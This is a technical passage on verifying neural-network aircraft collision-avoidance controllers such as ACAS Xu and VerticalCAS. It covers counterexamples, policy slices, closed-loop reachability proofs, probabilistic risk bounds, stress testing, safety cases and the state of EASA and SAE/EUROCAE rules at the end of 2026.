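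Rounding can make a counterexample borderline. In 2026 the organisers accepted a counterexample only if its input lay exactly within the stated bounds. If its output missed the condition by up to 0.0001, they didn't penalise the tool that reported it, but they didn't let it overturn another tool's proof either. On the original ACAS Xu score scale, 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.04.

### Safeable advisories in VerticalCAS

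The ten properties describe sensible advisories, but none mentions a collision. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* derived its requirement from the aircraft's motion and applied it across the whole VerticalCAS state space. The study trained nine networks, one per previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 units. In slices for a climbing ownship and a level intruder, the networks' advisories looked like a smoothed version of the table's, and the researchers wrote that the network "appears to represent the table well".

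An advisory is *safe* if the ownship can follow it for the rest of the encounter without an NMAC. Requiring every advisory to be safe would be too strict, because the controller can change its advisory every second. An advisory is *safeable* if the ownship can follow it for one second and still escape afterwards, using the strongest climb or descent that the system can then issue. For example, a climb towards an intruder above may be safeable if a hard descent one second later would still avoid an NMAC.

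In some states no advisory is safeable, and it would be unfair to blame the network there. If $U_a$ is the set of states where advisory $a$ is not safeable, a counterexample is a state $s$ with

$$s \in U_{\pi(s)} \quad \text{and} \quad s \notin \bigcap_b U_b$$

The network chose an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one existed. If the encounter starts in a state with a safeable advisory and the controller always chooses one, the ownship avoids the intruder under the study's model of motion.

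These sets have curved boundaries because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola, but Reluplex accepts only straight-edged regions. The researchers therefore replaced each curve with short straight segments, placed to enlarge the unsafeable region slightly. They also divided the ownship's climb rates into 100 bands of 2 ft/s, used the worst rate in each band, and cut the regions into small pieces by tau. The resulting 42,032 searches took 11 hours on nine processor threads.

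Reluplex found a counterexample in 9.4% of the searches, for a total of 3,957. (The paper prints 9.14%, apparently a typo for 9.41%.) The clear-of-conflict (COC) advisory accounts for about two thirds of the counterexamples.

| Advisory issued by the network | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| COC | 2,605 |
| DNC (do not climb) | 58 |
| DND (do not descend) | 33 |
| DES1500 | 222 |
| CL1500 | 118 |
| SDES1500 | 325 |
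| SCL1500 | 185 |
| SDES2500 | 212 |
| SCL2500 | 199 |

The detailed counts are also asymmetric. The networks issued an unsafeable DES1500 after "do not descend" in 133 searches, but the mirror-image error, an unsafeable CL1500 after "do not climb", in only 47. Up and down should be equivalent in this model, so the difference probably comes from training.

The 9.4% doesn't measure how often the network errs, because each search covers a small region and stops at its first counterexample. A region with one bad point counts the same as a region full of them. The total also depends on how small the researchers made the regions. For a previous advisory of COC, the main run found 456 counterexamples. A follow-up on the same network found 1,476, presumably because it used more and smaller regions. In the follow-up, the researchers tried five segment lengths, from 0.125 to 2 seconds, each with straight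 edges that either enlarged or shrank the unsafeable region. All ten versions gave 1,476 counterexamples, so the straight-line approximation didn't cause the errors.

A counterexample shows that the network's advisory removed a guaranteed escape that another advisory would have kept. It does not mean that the aircraft will collide. The definition assumes the worst flight path that complies with the advisory, and that the horizontal closing speed may drop to zero once the aircraft overlap horizontally, so the ownship has to stay clear in altitude indefinitely. In most real encounters, the intruder passes within seconds. Some counterexample states may also never arise in flight.

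The study also counts some advisories as safeable that would not leave enough time if the pilot responded with a realistic delay. It assumes an immediate response and leaves delay to future work.

### Slices through a counterexample

A counterexample is a short list of numbers, and a slice through it shows the advisories around it. The slice holds the fixed inputs at the counterexample's values and varies the two plotted inputs as usual. Outlining the unsafeable region on the slice shows how far the wrong advisory extends into that region. A second panel with the same slice of the score table shows whether the table already contained the error.

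Two of the study's slices show why this is worth doing. In one, a large area of COC overlaps the region where COC is unsafeable, at low tau and nearly equal altitude. The network gives no alert in this overlap, even though a collision is imminent and another advisory would still leave an escape. This is a serious defect, and the study suggests changing both the policy and the network to discourage COC there.

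In the other slice, the unsafeable regions for DES1500 and CL1500 meet at a single point. No other advisory is safeable nearby, so the network can avoid counterexamples only if its border between the two advisories runs exactly through that point. The network's border misses it slightly, and an approximation will almost always fail a requirement this exact.

Both cases count toward the same total, and a reader can tell them apart only by looking at the pictures. The study doesn't report how many of the 3,957 are of each kind, although it does report that many lie on a border between two alerts.

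There are too many slices to inspect individually, so the researchers plotted all the counterexamples after a COC advisory on one heat map of relative altitude against tau. The counterexamples were densest at a tau of around seven seconds. An ordinary climb from level flight still works until 5.6 seconds, by the calculation for the COC hole, so a one-second delay slightly before then may leave too little time to escape. The natural next step is to plot slices with a previous advisory of COC at several climb rates and look closely at a tau of 6 to 8 seconds.

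The heat map also has artefacts. Its vertical stripes appear because Reluplex tends to return points on the edge of a search region. Its middle is empty because the researchers did not search the area where no advisory is safeable. Someone who read the map as a slice might think the states in that area are the safest, when they are the most dangerous.

To avoid the single-point problem, the researchers proposed a weaker requirement, *safeable2*, which applies only where at least two advisories are safeable. This allows some flexibility in where the network's borders fall, but it excludes states with exactly one safeable advisory, where a wrong advisory is most dangerous. A slice that marks those states separately would keep them visible.

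### Mapping a whole advisory region

A verifier starts with a box of inputs and checks the advisories, while a preimage method starts with an advisory and finds all the inputs that lead to it. For COC, for example, the result is the full COC region across every input dimension. This region consists of polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions.

An exact preimage needs the network's linear pieces, as an exact slice does, but in all dimensions, where there can be far too many. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, avoid this by approximating the region. If the weighted sum $h$ of a ReLU unit lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, two straight lines enclose the unit's output:

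$$\alpha h \;\le\; \max(0,h) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(h-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper line is $0.75h + 0.75$. Carrying such lines through the network gives a linear lower bound on COC's margin over each other advisory. The points where all these bounds are positive form a polytope, inside which COC is certain to be selected. If the polytope fills too little of the true region, the method splits the box and repeats the calculation on each half. Using upper bounds instead gives an outer region, and COC is certain not to be selected outside it.

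The table shows average results for nine small VerticalCAS networks. The exact method is an earlier one by Matoba and Fleuret.

| Method | Polytopes | Time | Volume compared with the true region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131 | 6,363 s | 100% |
| Inner approximation | 15 | 10.8 s | 90.8% |
| Outer approximation | 1 | 1.0 s | 104.1% |

The hardest outer approximation was far from this average, with 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

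Once the polytopes have been computed, any slice through them takes little further computation, because fixing all but two inputs turns each polytope into a polygon without evaluating the network again. Points inside the inner region can be coloured with certainty, points outside the outer region can be ruled out, and points between the two stay grey because they are undetermined.

Preimages also show where a property holds. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) compares an earlier version of the preimage method with the verifier α,β-CROWN on a controller that balances a pole. In one test, the verifier showed that the requirement did not hold for every input in a given range. The preimage method mapped about 95% of the region where it did hold, using two polytopes, in 3.6 seconds. For a collision-avoidance network, a map like that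 would show whether a property fails almost everywhere in the input range or only in one corner.

Covering a region with polytopes has considerable limits. The VerticalCAS networks in these tests had one hidden layer of 21 units, while the networks in the safe-regions study had 270 units and those for ACAS Xu had 300. For a larger controller, with two layers of 256 units, Zhang and colleagues needed up to 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to cover 75% of a region. The uncovered part is likely to lie along the borders, where errors are most common. A part's share of the region's volume also isn't the probability that an encounter falls in it, because traffic isn't spread evenly over the region.

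### Counterexamples that the experts dismissed

All these methods need someone to decide which advisory is correct. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) tried to infer the correct advisory from the training data. It grouped 2.66 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network into clusters of nearby points with the same correct advisory. For example, if every known point in a dense cluster should get strong right, the points between them presumably should too. It then used Reluplex to search each cluster for a point where the network scored another advisory as better.

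The researchers checked the 40 densest of about 7,100 clusters for up to 12 hours each. In 18 clusters, Reluplex ruled out every wrong advisory. In nine, it ruled out some before time ran out. It reached no result in three and found counterexamples in six. The paper doesn't account for the other four.

The 18 proofs cover only a small part of each cluster. The clusters are balls defined by straight-line distance. Reluplex can't handle that measure, so the researchers used the sum of the absolute differences across the inputs instead. In five dimensions, the resulting diamond-shaped region has about 5% of the ball's volume.

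The researchers found counterexamples in six clusters and asked the networks' developers which counterexamples would count as real errors. The developers wanted the relative heading and both speeds to match those of nearby inputs with correct advisories. The researchers therefore cut each cluster with two planes, one fixed at the heading and speeds of the cluster's centre and the other at the combination that occurred most often in the cluster. Only range and bearing varied, as in a position slice. Four clusters still had counterexamples on at least one plane, and the other two had none on either.

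The experts agreed that the remaining cases were valid errors, but described them as small-range or border cases that were not "interesting or crucial enough". Some were strong left turns where the label was strong right, an error that may matter little near the border between left and right or at very short range.

The experts may well be right, but they judged only four clusters from one network, and did so informally, and the study didn't simulate the encounters. A simple check would be to compare the score table's values for the wrong advisory and the correct one. The difference should be near zero for a harmless border case. A counterexample with a large difference needs a closer look, however small the region around it.

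## How to check whole encounters and not single advisories

A wrong advisory does not always lead to a collision, and a series of advisories can lead to one even if each looks right. After every decision, the ownship turns or climbs, the encounter geometry changes, and the advisory just issued becomes the previous advisory for the next decision. A slice shows only one of these decisions, so checking a whole encounter requires studying the controller in closed loop with the aircraft it steers.

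### One encounter across four slices

The equations of motion that Julian and Kochenderfer give for HorizontalCAS are simple enough to follow an encounter by hand. If the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at $u$ radians per second (left is positive), the intruder's position one second later, measured from the ownship's new position but along its old heading, is

$$\Delta x = x + v_{\text{int}}\cos\psi - v_{\text{own}}\frac{\sin u}{u}, \qquad \Delta y = y + v_{\text{int}}\sin\psi - v_{\text{own}}\frac{1-\cos u}{u}$$

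The ownship now points in a new direction, so the axes have to turn with it:

$$x' = \Delta x\cos u + \Delta y\sin u, \qquad y' = \Delta y\cos u - \Delta x\sin u, \qquad \psi' = \psi - u$$

Suppose an intruder starts 5,000 ft away on a collision course, at a relative heading of −90°, with 11 seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The advisories in the table are invented, but the positions follow from the equations, using turn rates of 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one.

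| Second | Range | Bearing | Relative heading | Tau | Previous advisory | Network (previous advisory, tau) | New advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 ft | 42.8° | −90° | 11 s | COC | COC, 10 s | weak right |
| 1 | 4,729 ft | 44.3° | −88.5° | 10 s | weak right | weak right, 10 s | weak right |
| 2 | 4,462 ft | 45.9° | −87° | 9 s | weak right | weak right, 5 s | strong right |
| 3 | 4,201 ft | 49.0° | −84° | 8 s | strong right | strong right, 5 s | strong right |

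The four decisions come from four different networks, and each row belongs to a different slice.

The first slice is correct only for the first point on the intruder's path, because it shows the advisories for a relative heading of −90°, a tau of 11 seconds and a previous advisory of COC. By the fourth point, the ownship is already in a strong right turn, and the penalties for weakening or reversing it affect the next advisory. The first slice leaves out those penalties, so it could show COC or a weak turn where the controller would keep advising a strong right turn.

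The shape of the path is also misleading. Between the last two rows, the bearing grows by about 3°, almost entirely because the ownship has turned. On the plot, the intruder appears to jump about 220 ft sideways, although it is flying straight.

A strip of small slices avoids both problems. Each panel uses the inputs of one decision and marks the intruder's position at that moment. Another option is to draw the aircraft's tracks on a map in fixed coordinates. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues do this in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, where the colour of each decision point shows which advisory the controller issued.

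Real advisories for such a strip have to come from a simulation. MathWorks' *Integrate ACAS Xu Neural Networks into Simulink*, added in the 2026 release, connects all 45 networks to models of two aircraft and runs the Left Abeam encounter for 200 seconds. It rejects any network output whose inputs lie outside the permitted range. The ownship flies between waypoints whenever it has no turn advisory, so under COC it may turn back towards its route, and possibly towards the intruder. Most of the proofs below instead assume that it flies straight under COC.

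### Following every encounter at once

A simulation follows one encounter from one starting state. Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 study follows all of them together, by computing the reachable set. Its method has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into small boxes, called cells.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in each cell.
3. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
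4. For each marked cell and each of its advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that this region touches.
5. Repeat step 4 until it marks an NMAC cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

The method deliberately overestimates the set of states that the aircraft can reach. If a cell contains a border between two advisories, the method assumes that the controller could issue either one anywhere in the cell. The marked cells therefore include every state that the real system can reach. If no marked cell contains an NMAC, the real system can't reach one, as long as the aircraft move within the assumed limits.

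A single cell shows how the extra states arise. Suppose a level intruder is 300 to 310 ft above an ownship climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s, and the network can issue DES1500 or COC there. DES1500 accelerates the ownship downwards at 12.2 ft/s², which puts the intruder 304.1 to 316.1 ft above it a second later. COC allows up to 3 ft/s² either way, which gives 296.5 to 311.5 ft. Together the two regions span about 20 ft, but the 10 ft cells they overlap cover 290 to 320 ft. Each of those cells then spreads in the same way during the next second.

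For VerticalCAS the researchers used 653,600 cells, with the smallest near the intruder's altitude. Running 52.5 million queries on these cells with the verifier Reluval took 5.5 hours of processor time. The analysis began with every cell at a tau of 40 seconds. At each step it also added the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, because an intruder can enter the range from above or below when tau is already less than 40 seconds.

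An encounter doesn't end when tau reaches zero, because an intruder flying alongside at the same speed could stay close indefinitely. The analysis therefore continued until the reachable set stopped changing, 29 seconds after tau reached zero. The set contained no NMAC cells, so under the assumed motion the networks are safe for all time against intruders in level flight.

### How much the aircraft may deviate

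The first run assumed that the ownship accelerates at exactly the average rate for each alert. The researchers then allowed every acceleration to be off by up to $\delta$. They widened the COC limits, initially 3 ft/s² in either direction, by the same amount.

| $\delta$ | Least vertical separation at tau zero | After the set settles | Safety proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s² | 390 ft | 530 ft | yes |
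| 1 ft/s² | 375 ft | 530 ft | yes |
| 2 ft/s² | 215 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 3 ft/s² | 200 ft | 510 ft | yes |
| 4 ft/s² | 113 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 5 ft/s² | 101 ft | 420 ft | yes |
| 6 ft/s² | 12 ft | | no |

At 5 ft/s², the proof succeeds with a margin of one foot over the 100 ft threshold for an NMAC. The acceleration limits in that proof cover every response to an alert in the model used to optimise the policy. They don't cover every response to COC, for which the model lets the ownship accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² but the proof allows only 8. This gap is hard to avoid because the optimisation weights an unlikely acceleration by its probability, while a reachability proof has to allow for it happening every second.

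HorizontalCAS was much harder to check, requiring 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. Under the strictest limits, the intruder never turns, and the ownship flies straight under COC and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second when alerted. The researchers proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart under these limits. The set stopped changing 115 seconds after tau reached zero.

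That margin is comfortable, but it depends on very narrow assumptions. Relaxing the turn rates even slightly made an NMAC reachable. The networks retrained with a lower alerting cost tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, far less than the 1 degree per second that the optimisation allows the intruder. The researchers also couldn't prove safety when both aircraft fly at the same speed, which is the setting in the released code. In principle, an intruder as fast and agile as the ownship can chase it into an NMAC no matter which advisories are given.

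### Late pilots and uncertain positions

The same study found two problems that a single slice would not show. The first arises when a VerticalCAS pilot takes up to three seconds to respond, so the ownship may be following any of the last three advisories. With this delay, many NMAC states become reachable.

The cause is repeated reversals. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the controller advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older advisory to climb. Once the ownship rises above the intruder, the controller advises a climb. If the pilot then carries out the earlier descent, the ownship comes back down towards the intruder, even though both advisories are shown correctly in their slices.

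Comparing two slices, one with a previous advisory to climb and one with a previous advisory to descend, can at least hint at the problem. The border between climbs and descents should lie at a different altitude in each slice, and between the two borders the controller keeps the direction it has already advised. An ownship climbing at 1,500 ft/min gains 75 ft in three seconds, so if the borders are closer together than that, a single response that comes three seconds late can carry it across both.

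Julian and Kochenderfer tested a remedy that allowed only one reversal per encounter. Whenever the system would have issued a second, it repeated the previous advisory instead. With this rule, no NMACs occurred, even with the three-second delay. A slice of the modified system must also fix the number of reversals so far, because the same geometry can now produce two different advisories.

The second problem is sensor error. The researchers allowed the measured position of a HorizontalCAS intruder to be wrong by up to 5% of its range in each direction, or 200 ft at a range of 4,000 ft. Enlarging the cells to allow for this error made Reluval take about 100 times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could issue either strong left or strong right, whatever the previous advisory was. The ownship could therefore keep switching between left and right turns, making no progress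 in either direction, until the intruder reached it.

The analysis may overstate the danger because it lets the error jump from one extreme to the other every second and leaves out the weighted average over possible positions that ACAS X uses in flight. The researchers suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or applying the same limit as in the vertical system, but they didn't test either for this case.

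A slice can still help to find where the advisories might swing between strong left and strong right. A square around the intruder, extending 5% of its range in each direction, covers every position the controller might receive as input. If the square contains both advisories in each of the five slices, one per previous advisory, sensor error alone could cause the swinging.

### What a failed proof means

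A reachability proof can fail even when the controller is safe, because the NMAC may be among the extra states that the method adds. Irfan and colleagues got an inconclusive result for their ACAS sXu networks on a grid of 6.86 million cells. On a finer grid of 34.6 million cells, with the same assumptions about the aircraft, they proved that the same networks keep at least 1,000 ft of horizontal separation. For the score table, they could guarantee only 781 ft.

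The guarantee also depends on the starting states. When the researchers considered only encounters that begin at equal altitude and maximum range, they could guarantee 820 ft for the networks even with turn rates off by 0.5 degrees per second. When they included intruders arriving from above and below, they could guarantee only 475 ft, even though the turn-rate error was only 0.2 degrees per second.

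Their results also show that faults in single decisions do not always cause faults in encounters. Before the closed-loop analysis, they checked whether the networks give the expected advisory throughout regions where all the surrounding table entries agree. The typical network did so in 99.66% of the volume tested, but for one network the figure was only 67%. The closed-loop proof succeeded anyway, but it covers only one pair of speeds, so wrong advisories at other speeds could still cause faults in encounters.

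To show that a controller is unsafe, someone has to find an encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran did this for the 45 ACAS Xu networks by working backwards. They divided all possible NMACs into small sets of states and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, with the inputs rounded to a grid, to see which of them would have produced that advisory. They repeated this second by second. The rounded controller has a collision if any path reaches back to a range of more than 60,760 ft, where encounters begin, and is safe if every path ends before that.

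Rounding changes the controller slightly, so the researchers made the grid finer until aircraft also collided under the original networks. These collisions don't depend on any approximation, and anyone can replay them. The rounded system was safe under stricter limits on the ownship's speed.

### Why proofs for the same networks seem to disagree

Two other groups had reached more reassuring results for the 45 networks. One of them, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, built ten test encounters, including Left Abeam, and checked each with two reachability tools. The ownship avoided the intruder in all ten, even when its starting position was uncertain by up to 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other. All ten take place at equal altitude, so they use only five of the 45 networks, and the controller decides every two seconds instead of every second. The ten small groups of starting states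 leave out nearly all possible encounters, so collisions found elsewhere don't contradict these results.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) checked a wider range of encounters in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They considered every direction from which an intruder can enter a circle of 8,000 ft around the ownship, with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds (700 ft/s for the ownship, 600 ft/s for the intruder). They split these starting states into 198,764 small sets and followed each forward for up to 20 seconds. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was around 75% for intruders from the left or right and at least 85% for those from other directions. Head-on slices are the most common in the literature, but intruders straight ahead were not the hardest case.

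The remaining 9.7% contains the unproved states, which are the ones to check for possible collisions. Some may be safe, and others may leave too little time for any controller, because a head-on intruder at these speeds covers 8,000 ft in about six seconds. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the list of unproved states in flight to switch to a more robust controller when an encounter starts in one of them.

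They also criticise an earlier reachability method for checking the aircraft's positions only at separate instants. The 2019 study also uses one-second steps, but this doesn't undermine its HorizontalCAS result. The aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s, so between two checks they can come at most about 193 ft closer than they are at the nearer check, which leaves over 850 ft of the proved 1,046 ft separation. The one-foot margin in VerticalCAS is too small to allow for movement between checks.

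Results on vertical controllers appear to conflict in a similar way. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked whether the VerticalCAS networks always stay within a set of rules that earlier researchers had proved to keep two aircraft apart forever. For level intruders, the networks do so after only two of the eight possible alerts, "do not climb" and "do not descend". The researchers mapped all the failures after the other six, finding 49,428 separate regions after DES1500 alone. In one example, the network switches from a climb to a strengthened descent, and an NMAC follows six seconds later.

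The 2024 result is compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's 2019 proof that a VerticalCAS system is safe. The 2019 networks have five layers of 25 units, while those in the 2024 study have six layers of 45. The 2024 study also checks whether the ownship is safe from every state in which the rules could still protect it, including states the networks would never have brought it to, whereas the 2019 study checks only states that an encounter can reach from its beginning. The 2024 study ignores COC advisories, so a "safe" result there does not show that alerts come early enough.

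In 2026 much of the work on these networks, including the competition searches that Ladner and colleagues report, still concerned single decisions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a network violates one of the ten ACAS Xu properties, but it doesn't follow what the aircraft do next.

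### How likely a collision is

Reachability treats an NMAC that happens once in a billion encounters like one that happens every day. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with an upper limit on the probability. They also divide the state space into cells and use Reluval to find the advisories possible in each. For a cell $c$ with possible advisories $A_c$, the limit is

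$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, P(c')$$

where $T$ is the probability of moving to cell $c'$ in the next second. NMAC cells have a probability of one. The calculation always assumes the worst advisory in the cell, and for each acceleration it assumes the worst cell that the aircraft could end up in.

The pilot model is pessimistic. The ownship follows the previous advisory instead of the current one, a one-second delay, and after any alert it accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Even so, the probability of an NMAC stays below 0.0605 for every state with 40 seconds to go. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 ft below. When both start level after a COC, the probability stays below 0.0473.

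The 6% chance of an NMAC is an upper bound for the worst starting state with an unreliable pilot. It can't be compared with the compression study's rates of about 1.5 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, which are averages over realistic traffic. The bound seems fairly tight, since 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points gave similar, slightly lower probabilities.

As with the yes-or-no proofs, the limit depends on the size of the cells. In a simpler version of the problem, with the intruder always descending at 90 ft/s, 340,000 cells gave a useless limit of 1.0. For the same networks, the limit fell to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0268 with 12 million. The method therefore uses small cells only where the advisory or the risk changes quickly. The full analysis still took about ten days. Early in the project, the method also revealed an error in how the researchers had generated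 the policy, which they say would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

Both kinds of guarantee need networks small enough for a verifier to handle. Adaptive stress testing needs only a simulator, so it also works on a complete system, including its tables, in-flight penalties and coordination messages. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances in the simulation. It is rewarded for causing a collision, and the reward is larger if the disturbances were likely. This produces a list of the most probable ways the system can fail.

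*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues) applies adaptive stress testing to a prototype of ACAS sXu. Because the drones are small, it counts a failure only when two come within 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically. Such failures are so rare that ordinary random simulation needs expert guidance to find them. Adaptive stress testing found them effectively without that guidance, and the researchers sorted them into categories. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) uses the same approach on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The easiest way to try this is probably with the interactive notebooks from a JuliaCon talk (2025), which run several validation methods on a pair of aircraft.

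A stress test that finds no failure is weaker evidence than a proof, because the search may have missed one. When a test does find a failure, its log contains all the data needed to draw a strip of slices. The strip shows either the second at which the advisory went wrong or that no single advisory was wrong.

### Drawing reachable sets and risk on a slice

Closed-loop results are more useful when they share axes with the policy. Irfan and colleagues plot both their policy slices and their reachable sets by distance ahead and distance to the side, so readers can overlay one on the other. However, their reachable-set plots combine all headings, and the colour shows how many of the 360 one-degree headings are reachable at each position. An overlay should use only the reachable-set cells that match the slice's heading and tau, and also its previous advisory if the analysis recorded it.

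Greying out the unreachable cells helps readers tell whether an odd patch can matter, which a plain slice doesn't show. A wrong advisory in a grey cell can't affect any encounter that fits the assumptions. A wrong advisory in one of the other cells may not affect any either, because the analysis marks some cells as reachable that no real encounter enters. The caption has to include the assumed turn rates and starting states. If the proof assumed that the intruder never turns, an intruder can enter the grey area by turning, or when the ownship approaches it while avoiding another aircraft.

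Julian and Kochenderfer tested how close an intruder can be before HorizontalCAS has to start reacting. They proved safety for every starting position outside a circle that extends 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it. The proof failed for a smaller circle extending 10,000 ft ahead. Drawn on a slice, the larger circle separates the area where the controller can safely ignore an intruder for now from the area where its advisories may decide the outcome. Genin, in *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, applies a similar idea to a simplified vertical controller. He first finds the critical states, where the choice of action determines future safety, and then checks the network exhaustively there.

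Risk is easier to read in a second panel than in an overlay that puts two sets of colours on one plot. For VerticalCAS, the panel beside the advisory plot shows the limit $P(c)$ over the same altitudes and values of tau. With a level ownship and an intruder descending at 90 ft/s, the high-risk band rises from the NMAC region by about 900 ft for every ten seconds of tau. The alert region should cover most of that band, and any stretch of COC inside the band needs an explanation.

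High risk alone doesn't mean that the advisory is wrong, since close to a collision every advisory is risky. A third panel can separate the two cases by plotting

$$E(c) = P(c, a_{\text{issued}}) - \min_a P(c,a)$$

where $P(c,a)$ is the risk after issuing advisory $a$ in cell $c$. The patch of COC next to an unavoidable collision has a high $P$ but an $E$ near zero. A late alert has a high $E$, because another advisory would have been safer. Unlike the price calculated from the score table, $E$ leaves out the penalties for alerting and reversing, so it measures collision risk alone. It is only an estimate, because the difference between two upper limits isn't itself a limit, and cells with a high $E$ are worth simulating before anyone changes the controller.

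## What slices can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers break one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin of en route UK airspace* (2026) describes the parts of such a document under the broader name "assurance case". The table applies some of these parts to the neural version of HorizontalCAS, with invented entries.

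| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | what the whole argument supports | with one intruder, the networks are at least as safe as the score table |
| Context | what the system is and where it will operate | 40 networks, ownship at 200 ft/s, intruder at 185 ft/s |
| Strategy | how the argument divides the claim | separate arguments for the table, the networks and whole encounters |
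| Assumption | what the argument takes for granted | the intruder flies straight |
| Justification | why the team reasons this way | the table's own collision rate is already acceptable |

Closed-loop proofs and large simulations can support a goal claim like this one, but a few slices can't. Slices are more useful earlier, when developers look for faults and decide what to prove, and later, when they have to explain the controller to others.

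### Finding faults and choosing what to prove

After each training run, a developer can replot the same panels and look for new pockets, lopsided borders or missing colours. This is quick, but the panels lose value as evidence each time someone uses them to change the controller. The European aviation regulator, EASA, makes a similar point about test data in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). If developers change a model because of its test results, the test data may no longer be valid, and they may need a new, independent set.

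The same happens with slices. Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs worked much better on the repaired slice than on a slice at higher speeds. A safety case should therefore include slices that nobody looked at until the controller was final.

Slices also help in writing requirements for a verifier, as described earlier, but these requirements cover only the network. In its ACAS Xu example, MathWorks separates them from requirements on the complete system and tests the system requirements with simulated encounters.

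A slice can be direct evidence when the claim concerns a single plane. For example, an exact slice can prove or disprove that a network never advises strong left in a given window at one heading and one pair of speeds. Few safety cases will need such a narrow claim, except perhaps to show that a particular reported fault is gone.

### Explaining advisories to reviewers and pilots

EASA's concept paper distinguishes the explanations that developers, authorities and accident investigators need from those that people need while using the system. Developers and authorities want to know how inputs relate to outputs and where the model performs poorly. A policy slice is well suited to this purpose, especially when shown beside a slice of the score table.

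Slices are more useful for training pilots than for helping them during an encounter. EASA's definition of explainability includes "appropriate timing", and a plot of thousands of hypothetical intruder positions would only distract a pilot who has ten seconds to respond to a real one. In training, a pilot who has seen the notch of COC between the climb and descend advisories will understand why the system sometimes stays silent about an intruder at the same altitude. The instructor should mention that the slice assumes exact positions, or the pilot may expect the alert to begin at precisely the distance shown.

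Investigators could use slices after an incident. EASA wants operational recordings that let investigators reconstruct the sequence of the system's inputs and outputs. For a controller like HorizontalCAS, those are the values needed to draw one slice per decision, provided the recording includes tau and the previous advisory as the network received them. Investigators with only radar tracks would have to guess both.

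### Which rules apply at the end of 2026

No European document written specifically for learned components is a binding rule yet. EASA describes the 2024 concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance. Applicants can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open for consultation*). In September 2026, EASA still listed only the first proposal among its recent work (*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence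 in Aviation*), and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains.

The joint industry standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, isn't finished either. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

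Which of these documents would apply depends on how the controller came about:

- A score table is probably outside all of them, because it involves no training.
- A network trained to reproduce a table uses supervised learning, which the 2024 concept paper and the draft standard both cover.
- A controller trained by reinforcement learning has to wait. The first issue of the joint standard leaves it out, and EUROCAE expects a report on the gaps in June 2027. EASA did include reinforcement learning in the next version of its concept paper, which it announced in *EASA releases latest issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment* (2026). Comments on that version closed on 12 August.

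Even an imitation network may not qualify. Aviation assigns each component a development assurance level, from A, where failure would be catastrophic, to E, where failure would not affect safety. EASA will not initially accept supervised learning at levels A or B, and the joint standard also goes no higher than level C. A collision-avoidance unit can steer two aircraft into each other, so its safety assessment may well require level B. In that case, neither document would offer a route to approval, however good the evidence.

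The degree of automation also matters. EASA counts a system as Level 1, assistance to a human, if the pilot decides whether to follow its advisories. A drone that carries out advisories by itself is Level 2 if a remote pilot oversees it and can override it, and Level 3 if there is less human involvement than that. The 2024 paper doesn't cover Level 3.

### Whether visual inspection would meet any of the objectives

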